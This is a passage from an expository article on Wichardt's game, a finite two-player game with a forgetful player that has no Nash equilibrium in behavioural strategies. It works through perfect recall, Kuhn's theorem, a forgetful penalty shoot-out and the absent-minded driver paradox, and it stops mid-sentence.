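# Wichardt's game: a finite game with a forgetful player and no Nash equilibrium

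## Game trees, memory and two ways of randomising

Wichardt's game is a finite two-player game without a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only her own. Wichardt (2008) presented this counterexample in a four-page paper, *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. It doesn't contradict the theorem, usually taught in introductory game theory courses, that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. One player in Wichardt's game forgets her own earlier move, so two ways of randomising are no longer interchangeable for her. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium under one of them, but Wichardt's game has none under the other. According to *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018), Başar and Olsder had noted the problem informally in 1999.

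### Trees, information sets and matching pennies

An extensive-form game is a tree of moves, with play starting at the root. Each branching point belongs to one player or to chance, each branch is an action, and each end point carries a payoff for every player. In a zero-sum game the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so it is enough to list player 1's payoff at each end point.

Matching pennies is the usual small example. Two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 from player 2, and if they differ she loses 1 to him. The players move at the same time, but a tree puts one move after another, so the standard approach is to let one player go first and hide that move from the other. *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) turns a penalty kick into a tree in the same way. Player 1 chooses heads or tails at the root. Player 2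 then moves at one of two points, one after heads and one after tails, without knowing which one. Those two points form an information set, a group of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. He must therefore have the same actions at both points, and any rule he follows must treat them the same.

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by turning over his or her own coin. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1). She does best to show heads every time if q is above ½, and tails every time if q is below ½. If q is exactly ½, every p earns her 0. Player 2 faces the same calculation with the sign reversed, so the only pair at which neither can gain by changing strategy is p = q = ½, which is the Nash equilibrium of matching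 pennies.

### What a player can forget

A player has perfect recall if she always remembers what she knew and did earlier in the game. Harold Kuhn introduced the condition in 1953. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, quotes his wording, in which the rules allow each player to remember "everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices".

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a player's experience at a decision point as the ordered list of the information sets she has come through and the actions she took there. She has perfect recall exactly when all the points in any one information set have the same experience. If two points in the same set have different experiences, she has imperfect recall, because she has lost information that would have told them apart.

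Player 2 in matching pennies passes the test because he has made no earlier move, so his list is the same at both of his points. He doesn't know what player 1 did, but he never saw it, so he has forgotten nothing. A player fails the test if she chooses left or right, later chooses left or right again, and both points of her later choice are in one information set. The list at one point contains "left" and the list at the other contains "right". She knew her first choice when she made it, but she no longer knows it at her second move. A player can also forget something she saw, such as a card that chance dealt her.

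Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object that information sets mix the information a player gets under the rules with what she remembers, and they find it unclear how the rules of a game could stop anyone from remembering her own move. On their account, players may have perfect recall because their memories are perfect or because they get constant reminders of everything under the rules. They would describe the flow of information and the player's memory separately, and they show that combining the two can generate every ordinary information partition, including those that represent forgetting. This is a good objection about modelling, but it doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists, because the available strategies and their payoffs depend only on the tree and its information sets, whatever the reason for them.

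Wichardt's forgetful player knows that she has made her first move but forgets what she chose. *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) treats this as a simple kind of imperfect recall, in which a player remembers where she chose but not what she chose. Absentmindedness is a more severe kind, in which one play of the game can pass through the same information set more than once, so the player cannot tell whether she has already moved. The standard example is a driver who cannot distinguish one motorway exit from the next.

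### One draw before play, or a fresh draw at every move

A pure strategy fixes one action at each information set. The forgetful player chooses left or right at each of two information sets, which gives four pure strategies: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right.

A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, she draws one pure strategy at random before play and follows it throughout. With a behavioural strategy, she makes an independent random draw each time she reaches an information set. The two methods are equivalent in matching pennies, where each player moves once, but they can differ when a player moves twice and forgets something in between.

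The player can carry out the plan "left-left or right-right, half each" as a mixed strategy by tossing a fair coin before the game to choose between the two pure strategies. To imitate it with a behavioural strategy, the player would have to choose left with some probability a at the first move and some probability b at the second.

| Moves | Half-half plan | Independent draws | Two fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
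| left, left | ½ | ab | ¼ |
| left, right | 0 | a(1 − b) | ¼ |
| right, left | 0 | (1 − a)b | ¼ |
| right, right | ½ | (1 − a)(1 − b) | ¼ |

The plan never produces left-right, so independent draws can match it only if a(1 − b) = 0, which means a = 0 or b = 1. But she never plays left-left if a = 0, and never plays right-right if b = 1, so independent draws cannot reproduce the plan. In general, under independent draws, the probability of left-left times that of right-right equals the probability of left-right times that of right-left, since both products are a(1 − a)b(1 − b). Under the half-half plan, the first product is ¼ and the second is 0.

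The difficulty disappears if she remembers her first move, because her second choice then splits into two information sets, one after left and one after right. She can toss a fair coin to choose her first move and then repeat that move at the second. The draws are still independent, and she plays left-left or right-right with probability one half each.

### One forgetful person, or a team that cannot talk

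Whether a forgetful player should have mixed strategies depends partly on what the player represents. Piccione and Rubinstein give two readings. In the common one, the player is a single person with limited memory who takes several actions in a row. They add that the limit may lie in inference, since a driver may have a perfect picture of every junction in mind and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. The other reading goes back to Isbell (1957), who took the decision maker to be an organisation. Its agents share the same interests and act at different moments, but they have trouble communicating or can follow only simple instructions. In bridge, for example, North and South win or lose together but may not freely tell each other what cards they hold.

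Gimbert and colleagues use a smaller team, in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Someone then rolls a fair die with faces 0, 1 and 2. The team wins if the choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. In the simplest version, neither player sees the die or the other's choice. Treated as one player, the team "forgets" Alice's choice by the time Bob makes his. Heads-heads and tails-tails each win with probability ⅔, and the two mismatched plans each win with probability ⅓.

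The argument against mixed strategies is that they restore the memory the player is supposed to lack. To carry out the half-half plan, she must know at her second move how the coin fell before her first, and from that she can deduce her first move. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, set mixed strategies aside for this reason, and Piccione and Rubinstein likewise rule out any external device that would help the decision maker keep track. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) also treats behavioural strategies as the more natural choice because they require no memory, and credits the point to Kuhn.

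This is convincing for the single forgetful person but less so for a team. Alice and Bob could toss a coin together in the morning, remember the result, and later both play heads or both play tails accordingly, without communicating again. Behavioural strategies fit a team only if its members have no such shared toss to rely on. Lambert and colleagues prefer behavioural strategies but grant that mixed ones may suit a player with full power to plan ahead.

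Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger go further and consider perfect recall a mandatory assumption. In their view, a game without it does not properly capture rational behaviour. That seems too strict on the team reading, where every member may be perfectly rational and have an excellent memory, but the members cannot communicate with each other.

### What Nash and Kuhn proved

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A finite tree gives each player finitely many pure strategies, so the theorem applies to every finite extensive-form game, even if its players forget things. Wichardt's game therefore has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

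By Kuhn's theorem of 1953, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if, whatever the other players do, both reach each point of the tree with the same probability. Kuhn proved both directions, but most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient, as Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*.

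In *Lecture 13*, Sakos (2025) builds the behavioural strategy from conditional probabilities. At each information set, the player takes each action with the probability that the mixed strategy gives it, conditional on her own earlier actions. Under perfect recall, only one sequence of her own actions leads to each information set, so the conditional probability is a single number. For the half-half plan, the probability of left at the second move is 1 after left and 0 after right. A player who remembers her first move has two information sets at the second, so she can use both probabilities. A forgetful player has only one, where she would have to play left with probability 1 and also with probability 0, which is impossible.

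Converting a behavioural strategy into a mixed one requires weaker conditions than the reverse. The player makes all her independent draws before the game starts and writes the results down as a pure strategy. This works for a forgetful player as long as play never visits an information set twice. The method fails for an absentminded player, because a pure strategy repeats the same action at every visit while a behavioural strategy draws afresh.

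Together, the two theorems show that every finite game with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Kuhn's theorem gives each player a behavioural strategy with the same consequences as their mixed one. No player can gain by switching to another behavioural strategy, since an equivalent mixed strategy would have been a profitable deviation from the original equilibrium. Without perfect recall, at least one mixed strategy has no equivalent behavioural strategy. It may be a strategy that no equilibrium uses, and many games without perfect recall do have equilibria in behavioural strategies, but the two theorems leave open whether all of them do.

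### Why blends of best responses matter

One could try to get round Kuhn by applying Nash's own proof directly to behavioural strategies. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of best responses to it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, meaning a combination that belongs to its own set of best responses. Nash showed that one exists using Kakutani's theorem, which Glicksberg (1952) states for closed maps from a convex compact set to non-empty convex subsets of itself. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, so if two strategies are both best responses, every weighted average of them must also be a best response.

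Matching pennies shows what the condition is for. Player 1's best p is 0 when q is below ½ and 1 when q is above it. At q = ½ every p is equally good, so the graph of player 1's best responses includes the whole interval from 0 to 1 there. The graph of player 2's best responses has a similar shape turned on its side, and the two graphs cross at p = q = ½, which is the equilibrium. If only p = 0 and p = 1 were best responses at q = ½, player 1's graph would have a gap where the crossing should be, and there would be no equilibrium.

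If two mixed strategies both earn the maximum expected payoff, any blend of them does too, because the expected payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from its pure strategies. The expected payoff from a behavioural strategy depends on products of probabilities from different moves, and with a forgetful player, a blend of two best strategies can earn less than either. Alice and Bob have two best plans, heads-heads and tails-tails, each worth ⅔. If they instead blend the plans equally by each tossing a fair coin independently, their choices match half the time and the team wins with probability ½.

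When convexity fails, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, but one may still exist. Alice and Bob still have two optimal plans, and in a one-player game an optimal plan is an equilibrium by Nash's definition. Tewolde and colleagues note that every one-player game has an optimal plan, because the expected payoff is a polynomial in the player's probabilities and so attains its maximum on the closed, bounded set of strategies. A game with no equilibrium must therefore have a second player whose interests conflict with the forgetful player's.

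## Wichardt's game and the proof that it has no equilibrium

In Wichardt's game, the forgetful player, player 1, makes two choices in a row, each between two actions, and has forgotten the first when she makes the second. Player 2 then makes a single choice without having seen either of hers. The game is zero-sum and has no chance moves. In *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) redraw the tree with actions a and b at player 1's first move and c and d at her second, so her four pure strategies are a-c, a-d, b-c and b-d.

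The numbers that follow come from a published variant of Wichardt's game that Tewolde and colleagues call the forgetful penalty shoot-out. Player 1 is a footballer who picks a side before the whistle and picks again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She shoots properly only if the two choices match. Player 2 is the goalkeeper, who jumps left or right. Player 1's payoff is 3 if she scores and −1 if she doesn't, whether because the goalkeeper guessed her side or because her two choices differed.

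| Shooter's two choices | Keeper jumps left | Keeper jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | −1 | 3 |
| left, right | −1 | −1 |
| right, left | −1 | −1 |
| right, right | 3 | −1 |

Without the two middle rows, this would be matching pennies with different stakes and the roles reversed, because the shooter wants to choose differently from the keeper.

Let x be the probability that she chooses left before the whistle, y the probability that she chooses left at the kick, and q the probability that the keeper jumps left. She scores if she goes left twice and he goes right, which has probability xy(1 − q), or if she goes right twice and he goes left, which has probability (1 − x)(1 − y)q. A goal is worth 4 more than a failure, so her expected payoff is

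−1 + 4[xy(1 − q) + (1 − x)(1 − y)q].

### Why neither player can settle

Suppose there is an equilibrium with q below ½, so that the keeper favours the right. Left-left then scores with probability 1 − q, which is more than ½. Right-right scores with probability q, which is less than ½, and the two mismatched plans never score. For any x and y, the shooter's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from these four plans, so putting any weight on plans other than left-left lowers it. Her only best reply is therefore to go left both times. But the keeper's best reply to that is to jump left every time, which makes q equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption that q is below ½. The same argument with the sides swapped rules out every q above ½.

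The remaining case is q = ½. Left-left and right-right each score half the time, for an expected payoff of 1, while the mismatched plans still earn −1. To get the full 1 she must never mismatch, so x(1 − y) and (1 − x)y must both be zero, which happens only if x and y are both 1 or both 0. Her only best replies are therefore the pure strategies left-left and right-right. Against left-left the keeper would switch to jumping left every time, cutting her payoff from 1 to −1, and against right-right he would switch to jumping right. No value of q can be part of an equilibrium, so the game has none.

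Tossing a fair coin at every move, as in the equilibrium of matching pennies, is not an equilibrium here. The shooter's two choices agree half the time, and she beats the keeper in half of those cases, so she scores with probability ¼ and earns 0 on average. She could raise her average to 1 by going left twice. She needs to make the same choice twice without letting the keeper predict it, and she can't do both if she randomizes separately at each move.

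The game has no equilibrium because the shooter's set of best replies is not convex. The keeper is willing to randomise only if left-left and right-right are equally likely, which means x + y = 1. If we draw the shooter's strategies as points in a square, with x along one side and y along the other, this condition is a diagonal line. Her two best replies to q = ½ are the corners (1, 1) and (0, 0), one on each side of the diagonal. If every point on the segment between these corners were also a best reply, there would be an equilibrium where the segment crosses the diagonal, at (½, ½). But on that segment, where x and y have a common value t, her payoff is 1 − 4t(1 − t), which falls from 1 at either corner to ¼ a quarter of the way along and to its minimum of 0 at (½, ½).

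She can't improve on (½, ½) by changing only one of her two choices, because a fair coin at the other choice makes the sides match half the time whatever she does. A weaker notion, multiselves equilibrium, requires only this, but a Nash equilibrium also requires that she can't improve by changing both choices at once.

Checking cases by hand works when there are only three probabilities. For larger games, *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) uses the fact that expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities. Its method searches the strategies that meet first-order conditions necessary for equilibrium. The search converges to an equilibrium or certifies that none exists, and for almost all games it finishes in finitely many steps.

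In the shoot-out, the set consists of the profile in which every probability is ½, the one in which both players always go left, and the one in which both always go right. In the first, the shooter can gain 1 by always going left instead. In the other two, she earns −1 and can gain 4 by switching both her choices to the side opposite the keeper.

### How far from equilibrium the players are

The maximin and minimax values show that the players can't even come close to an equilibrium. Whatever strategies they choose, at least one of them has more than a trivial reason to change.

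Suppose the shooter commits to x and y and the keeper learns both. He covers whichever side she is more likely to complete, so she scores with probability equal to the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). Their product is x(1 − x) times y(1 − y). Neither factor can exceed ¼, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller number is at most ¼. She reaches that limit with x = y = ½. The most she can guarantee is therefore −1 + 4 × ¼ = 0, which is the maximin value.

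Now suppose the keeper commits to q and the shooter learns it. She shoots twice at the side he covers less and scores with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. He does best to choose q = ½, which holds her to −1 + 4 × ½ = 1. This is the minimax value, so the duality gap is 1 − 0 = 1, and learning the other player's probabilities is worth 1. In matching pennies both values are 0, so neither player suffers if the other learns his or her probabilities.

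Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a zero-sum game has an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some tolerance ε by changing strategy alone, then its duality gap is at most 2ε. In the shoot-out, the shooter has a reply worth at least 1 to any strategy the keeper chooses, so in an approximate equilibrium she must get at least 1 − ε. But the keeper has a reply to any strategy of hers that holds her to 0 or less, so she can get at most ε. Both bounds can hold only if ε is at least ½, so the shoot-out has no approximate equilibrium with a smaller tolerance. A tolerance of ½ is an eighth of the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game.

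That bound can be tightened to 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, which is the smallest tolerance that works. It is reached when the keeper tosses a fair coin and the shooter goes left with probability of about 0.71 at each choice, which earns her about 0.17. She could gain 0.83 by going left for certain, and he could gain the same amount by always jumping left. Exchanging left and right for both players gives the same tolerance. In every other profile, one of them could gain more by switching.

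### A coin tossed before the whistle

The game has an equilibrium if the shooter may use a mixed strategy. She tosses a fair coin before the game and goes left twice on heads and right twice on tails, so she never mismatches. She scores half the time whatever the keeper does, which guarantees her an expected payoff of 1. If he jumps left with probability ½, she can't do better than 1, so these strategies form an equilibrium and the value of the game is 1. No other mixed strategy guarantees her as much. The coin toss raises the payoff she can guarantee by 1, which is the size of the duality gap.

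Tewolde and colleagues point out this equilibrium but exclude it, along with all other mixed strategies, because a player who remembered the coin would in effect remember her first choice. Zheng and colleagues also warn that equilibria in mixed strategies may be impossible to carry out.

However, a player may be able to commit to a plan even if she can't remember her moves, and Lambert and colleagues allow mixed strategies in that case. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) assumes that players choose their strategies before the game starts, are committed to them and still know them later. It allows a player to choose at random among whole behavioural strategies, which includes the shooter's coin toss.

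An example from Halpern and Pass shows why it matters whether an agent remembers his plan. Chance moves left or right with equal probability. The agent sees the move and can stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If he continues, he forgets what he saw and must name the move, for 3 if he is right and −6 if he is wrong. A good plan is to stop after right, continue after left and then name left, which earns 2½ on average. The mirror-image plan earns the same. Either plan works well if the agent remembers which one he is following. If he forgets, he won't know which move to name, and Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent may stop at once and take the 2.

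The shooter faces the same problem even without a coin. When q = ½, left-left and right-right are equally good, and she can follow "left both times" only if she remembers at the kick that left was the plan. So the objection to mixed strategies must be that she remembers the plan but forgets the outcome of any random draw she makes while following it, not that she remembers nothing.

That kind of forgetting is coherent. It fits a player who works from fixed instructions, and Wichardt's result holds for that player. Neither is true of a player who can toss the coin before writing the instructions.

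### Forgetting only one's own actions

The coin works so well because the shooter forgets only her own action, and a player who knows her pure strategy can work out her own actions from it. Kaneko and Kline described games of this kind in 1995 under the name A-loss recall. Čermák and colleagues define the condition by comparing any two points in the same information set. Either the player took the same actions on the way to both, or at one of her earlier information sets she took a different action on the way to each.

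The shoot-out meets this condition because the two points in the game where she may be when she kicks differ only in what she did before the whistle. Halpern and Pass's example does not meet it, because the agent forgets a chance move. If he planned to continue in either case, he cannot infer the outcome of that move from remembering his plan. *Solving Extensive-Form Games Using Imperfect Recall Abstractions* (Čermák, 2018) states that in games with A-loss recall, mixed strategies completely make up for what the player has forgotten.

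For two-player games of this kind in which play never visits an information set twice, Čermák and colleagues give an exact test for an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. The test uses a restored game, which gives the player just enough memory for perfect recall by splitting each information set into groups of points with the same history of the player's own actions. The restored game has at least one equilibrium. The original game has one if and only if the restored game has an equilibrium in which the player behaves identically at all points in the same original information set. The player can use such an equilibrium in the original game because it doesn't depend on the restored memory.

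In the restored shoot-out the shooter has separate information sets for the kick, one after left and one after right. The value is 1, and to secure it she must complete left-left and right-right with probability ½ each. She must therefore toss a fair coin before the whistle, then always kick left after left and right after right. This is the only equilibrium, and it requires opposite behaviour at the two points that the original game joins into one information set. The test therefore fails, which proves again that the shoot-out has no equilibrium.

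A forgetful player who has to randomise can still pass the test. Čermák and colleagues analyse a game in which player 1 again makes two binary choices and forgets the first, but player 2 has three actions. In the shooter's terms, player 1 gets 3 under the first action if she went left twice, 3 under the second if she went right twice, and 1 under the third if her choices differed. She gets 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, player 2 uses the three actions with probabilities ⅕, ⅕ and ⅗, which gives each of player 1's plans an expected payoff of ⅗.

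To hold him there, she must play left-left with probability ⅕, right-right with probability ⅕ and a mismatch the rest of the time. She can do this with independent draws by going left with probability (5 + √5)/10, about 0.72, at one move and about 0.28 at the other. Each matching outcome then has probability 0.72 × 0.28, or about ⅕. This works because mismatches are useful to her here, and it doesn't matter how she divides them between left-right and right-left. In the shoot-out she must avoid mismatches entirely, but independent draws that sometimes produce left-left and sometimes right-right always produce some mismatches too.

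An equilibrium can also exist because nobody needs to randomise. *Combining Incremental Strategy Generation and Branch and Bound Search* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) gives an example with A-loss recall in which player 1 has two good plans and, against some play by her opponent, an even blend of them does much worse than either. Convexity fails as it does for the shooter. But player 2 has a pure strategy that is a best reply to both plans, and each plan is a best reply to it, so the game has two equilibria. For a game to have no equilibrium, the opponent must also have a reason to adapt to whichever plan player 1 chooses.

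### Earlier examples

Wichardt's paper, in volume 63 of *Games and Economic Behavior*, had two forerunners. One is Example 2.4 in Başar and Olsder's book, where Lambert and colleagues found the informal observation. The other is a by-product of Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen's proof, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* (2007), that it is computationally hard to decide whether a zero-sum game with forgetful players has an equilibrium.

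Their construction starts from a logical formula of m clauses. Each clause mentions three variables, some of them negated, and is satisfied if at least one of the three terms is true. Player 1 names a clause twice, and she can't tell the first occasion from the second. If she names two different clauses, she loses m³. If she names the same clause both times, player 2 sets its three variables to true or false without knowing which clause she named or what values he has already given. She gets 0 if his values satisfy the clause and 1 if they don't.

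Hansen and colleagues show that this game has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Suppose no assignment does, but the game still has an equilibrium. Player 1 can always secure at least 0 by naming one clause for certain, so in equilibrium she must keep the risk of the enormous fine small, which requires naming one particular clause with probability above 1 − 1/m. Player 2 could satisfy that clause every time, so Player 1's equilibrium payoff is below 1/m.

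If each variable takes the value that player 2 chooses more often, some clause fails, because no assignment satisfies them all. Player 1 would earn at least ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ by naming that clause twice, which is at least 1/m when there are eight or more clauses. She would gain by switching, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

A concrete case has three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of negating some, all or none of the variables. Every assignment fails exactly one clause, so the resulting game, with a fine of 512, has no equilibrium. Player 1 is in the shooter's position, because the fine forces her to repeat herself reliably and so makes her easy to predict. Wichardt's game needs only one player who forgets a single choice between two actions, whereas here player 1 is absentminded as well as forgetful, and player 2 forgets his own moves too. The non-existence result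 is also one half of an argument about computation.

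## The absent-minded driver, alone and against an opponent

When the shooter in the penalty game kicks, she has forgotten her first choice but knows she is making her second. The absent-minded driver can't tell whether she is making her first choice or her second. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the driver in a problem with no opponent.

The driver is in a bar, planning her trip home along the motorway. Home is off the second exit, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she can't turn back and must spend the night in a hotel, worth 1. The exits look alike and she won't remember whether she has already passed one, so they form a single information set and she needs one rule for both.

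Neither definite rule takes her home. Exiting whenever she can earns 0, and never exiting earns 1. Suppose instead that she continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh draw each time. She gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the hotel with probability p², so her expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin earns her 1¼. The best choice is p = ⅔, which earns 4/3.

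### The paradox at the exit

Now she is following this plan and comes to an exit. Over many trips, she reaches the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three out of every five exits she reaches are first exits. She therefore believes with probability ⅗ that this exit is the first.

Suppose she reconsiders, and thinks of continuing with some new probability r both here and at any later exit. If this is the first exit, the new rule is worth 4r − 3r². If it is the second, it is worth r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r. Weighting these by her beliefs gives

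⅗(4r − 3r²) + ⅖(4 − 3r) = 1.6 + 1.2r − 1.8r².

Keeping to r = ⅔ gives an expected payoff of 1.6, but r = ⅓ gives 1.8. She now wants to exit twice as often as she planned, though her tastes haven't changed. She has also learned nothing, because she knew in the bar that she would come to an exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't check it again unless her information or preferences change. The other is that she should always maximise her expected payoff given what she believes. The conflict arises even if the driver can't randomise her choice. Her best plan is to continue, which earns 1, but at an exit she thinks there is an even chance that it is the second, so leaving looks worth 2. If she then realises that she would also have left at the first exit, she concludes that she must be there now and should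 continue after all.

The only rule the driver would not change when re-planning in this way is to exit with probability 5/9. It averages about 1.19 per trip, less than the original plan.

A driver who acted on the calculation at every exit would do worse, because she would switch to ⅓ at the first exit of every trip and average only 1. The figure of 1.8 relies on a 40% chance that she is at the second exit, which is right only if she followed the old rule at the first. But if a chance to re-plan came up only once in a thousand exits, she would gain by switching. Switching would lower her average payoff by ⅓ at a first exit and raise it by 1 at a second. Since the odds are three to two that she is at a first exit, the net gain is 0.2. Whether she should switch therefore depends on whether her decision applies to every trip or only to the current one.

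### Controlling only the present exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but deny that this is inconsistent. They argue that a driver at one intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection", so she should take her behaviour at the other intersection as fixed at ⅔ and decide only what to do now.

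Exiting now earns 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first, so it is worth ⅖ × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1, so continuing is worth ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so she has no reason to abandon her plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by the same three economists, restates the conclusion that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. Piccione and Rubinstein had described this reasoning themselves, as the "modified multiself" approach, and had proved that every optimal plan is consistent with it.

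Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes rewriting the problem so that no path through the tree meets the same information set twice. The driver becomes two agents with the same interests. Chance decides which agent acts first, neither learns the order, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each continues with probability ⅔.

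Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that these assumptions are plausible but not the only possible ones. Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the original driver can't achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein also ask Aumann and colleagues what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that a change of action is a single event, when she will face identical circumstances again. They imagine a driver who uses a program to choose her action and can replace it, at any exit, with one that will run at every later exit, so that she does control what happens further on.

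The objection works for the driver with the program. But the driver in the original story has no such device, and a resolution she forms at one exit can't help her at the next if she has forgotten it. In her case, Aumann and colleagues have the stronger argument.

Their answer does depend on the belief of ⅗. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits it passes. She would assign probability ⅔ to being at the first exit, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so she would abandon the plan even if she controlled only the present exit. In a related example, they show that a person with such beliefs will accept bets that lose money on average.

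### The driver compared with the shooter

The driver has no opponent, so her best plan is a Nash equilibrium, whatever she should think on the road. This argument does not apply to the shooter, who has an opponent.

The driver needs to do different things at two exits she can't tell apart, which is possible only if she makes a fresh random draw at each one. The shooter has the opposite problem, because she needs to do the same thing twice without being predictable, and fresh draws can give her two different actions.

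| How she chooses | Driver's best average | Most the shooter can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Definite plan | 1 | −1 |
| One draw before play | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh draw at every move | 4/3 | 0 |

A draw before play only lets the driver choose at random between always exiting and always continuing. As Halpern and Pass point out, neither plan takes her off at the second exit. The shooter gains something from fresh draws, because the goalkeeper could exploit a definite plan, but they also sometimes make her choices mismatch, which lowers her payoff.

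The driver gains from randomizing only because she is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, which they credit to Isbell, that a lone player who is not absentminded cannot earn more from independent draws than from her best definite plan. Such a player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each information set, so she can replace each draw with a definite action without loss. The driver's payoff contains p² because she may use the same probability twice on one trip.

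An absentminded player with an opponent may need to randomise both before play and at each decision. Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in which nobody gains by switching to another mixed strategy, but such a player might still gain by randomising afresh at each decision, as the driver does when she gives up always continuing. According to Halpern and Pass, Isbell published a game in 1957 that has no equilibrium in either behavioural or mixed strategies. It has one only if players may choose at random, before play, among behavioural strategies. Isbell's example is half a century older than Wichardt's, which needs only ordinary forgetting. Isbell's must involve absentmindedness, since otherwise every behavioural strategy would have a mixed equivalent and Nash's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

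### The driver and the policeman

Lambert and colleagues give the driver an opponent, a policeman who is trying to catch her for a misdemeanour. He can wait at the first exit or on the motorway beyond both exits. A camera covers the second exit, so she can't escape there. If she gets away, she earns 1 and he loses 1. If he catches her, both get 0.

Let p again be the probability that she continues at each exit, and let q be the probability that he waits at the first. She escapes if she passes both exits while he is at the first, or if she leaves at the first while he is on the motorway. Her expected payoff is

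p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any q above 0, this is strictly convex in p, so every p strictly between 0 and 1 earns her less than the better of p = 0 and p = 1. If q is 0, her only best reply is to exit. In any equilibrium, then, she must either always exit or always continue. If she always exits, he waits at the first exit, and she would do better to continue. If she always continues, he waits on the motorway, and she would do better to exit. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

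As with the shooter, the driver's set of best replies is not always convex. When q = ½, she escapes half the time if she always exits or always continues, and less often for any p in between. The policeman is willing to randomise only if p² = 1 − p, so p ≈ 0.618. She then escapes with probability 0.382 whatever he does, and this is the most she can guarantee. He can limit her probability of escape to ½ by tossing a coin, so the duality gap is about 0.118.

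A coin toss in the bar would close the gap. If she always exits on heads and always continues on tails, she escapes half the time wherever he waits. Like the shooter, the driver now benefits from a single random draw before play, because the camera has made the second exit worthless and left her no reason to treat the two exits differently.

A larger game that contains this one can still have an equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues add an opening in which the driver may surrender, which gives each player 0, or try to escape. If she tries, the policeman may ram her car before she reaches the motorway, which gives each of them -1, or let her drive on. In one Nash equilibrium she surrenders because he is prepared to ram her. Neither player gains by changing strategy, but only because play never reaches the motorway. His threat isn't credible, since his payoff from ramming her is no higher than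 his payoff from letting her escape. The usual refinements of Nash equilibrium exclude such threats, and under them the larger game has no equilibrium.

### Changing one action at a time

Lambert and colleagues use a weaker notion, multiselves equilibrium, in which each player can reconsider only her current action, assuming that she will follow her original strategy everywhere else. Aumann and colleagues recommend this reasoning for the driver.

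Here she is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p) and at the second with probability p/(1 + p). If she exits, she escapes only if this is the first exit and the policeman is elsewhere, which has probability (1 − q)/(1 + p). If she continues from the first exit, she escapes with probability pq, because she must also continue at the second. From the second exit she escapes with probability q. Altogether, continuing succeeds with probability 2pq/(1 + p). She is indifferent when 2pq = 1 − q, and the policeman is indifferent when p² = 1 − p. Both conditions hold at

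p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 and q = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

Over the whole trip, she escapes with probability 0.382. Against the same policeman, she would escape with probability 0.553 by always exiting and 0.447 by always continuing. The pair is still a multiselves equilibrium because each of these improvements changes her behaviour at both exits.

The game has one other multiselves equilibrium, which is worse for her. She always exits and the policeman always waits at the first exit, so he catches her every time. Continuing once wouldn't help, because she would then exit in front of the camera, but continuing twice would always free her.

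Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has a multiselves equilibrium. Their proof builds on Gilboa's idea of splitting the driver into two agents whom chance assigns to the exits at random. If one agent continues with probability p₁ and the other with p₂, the driver escapes with probability

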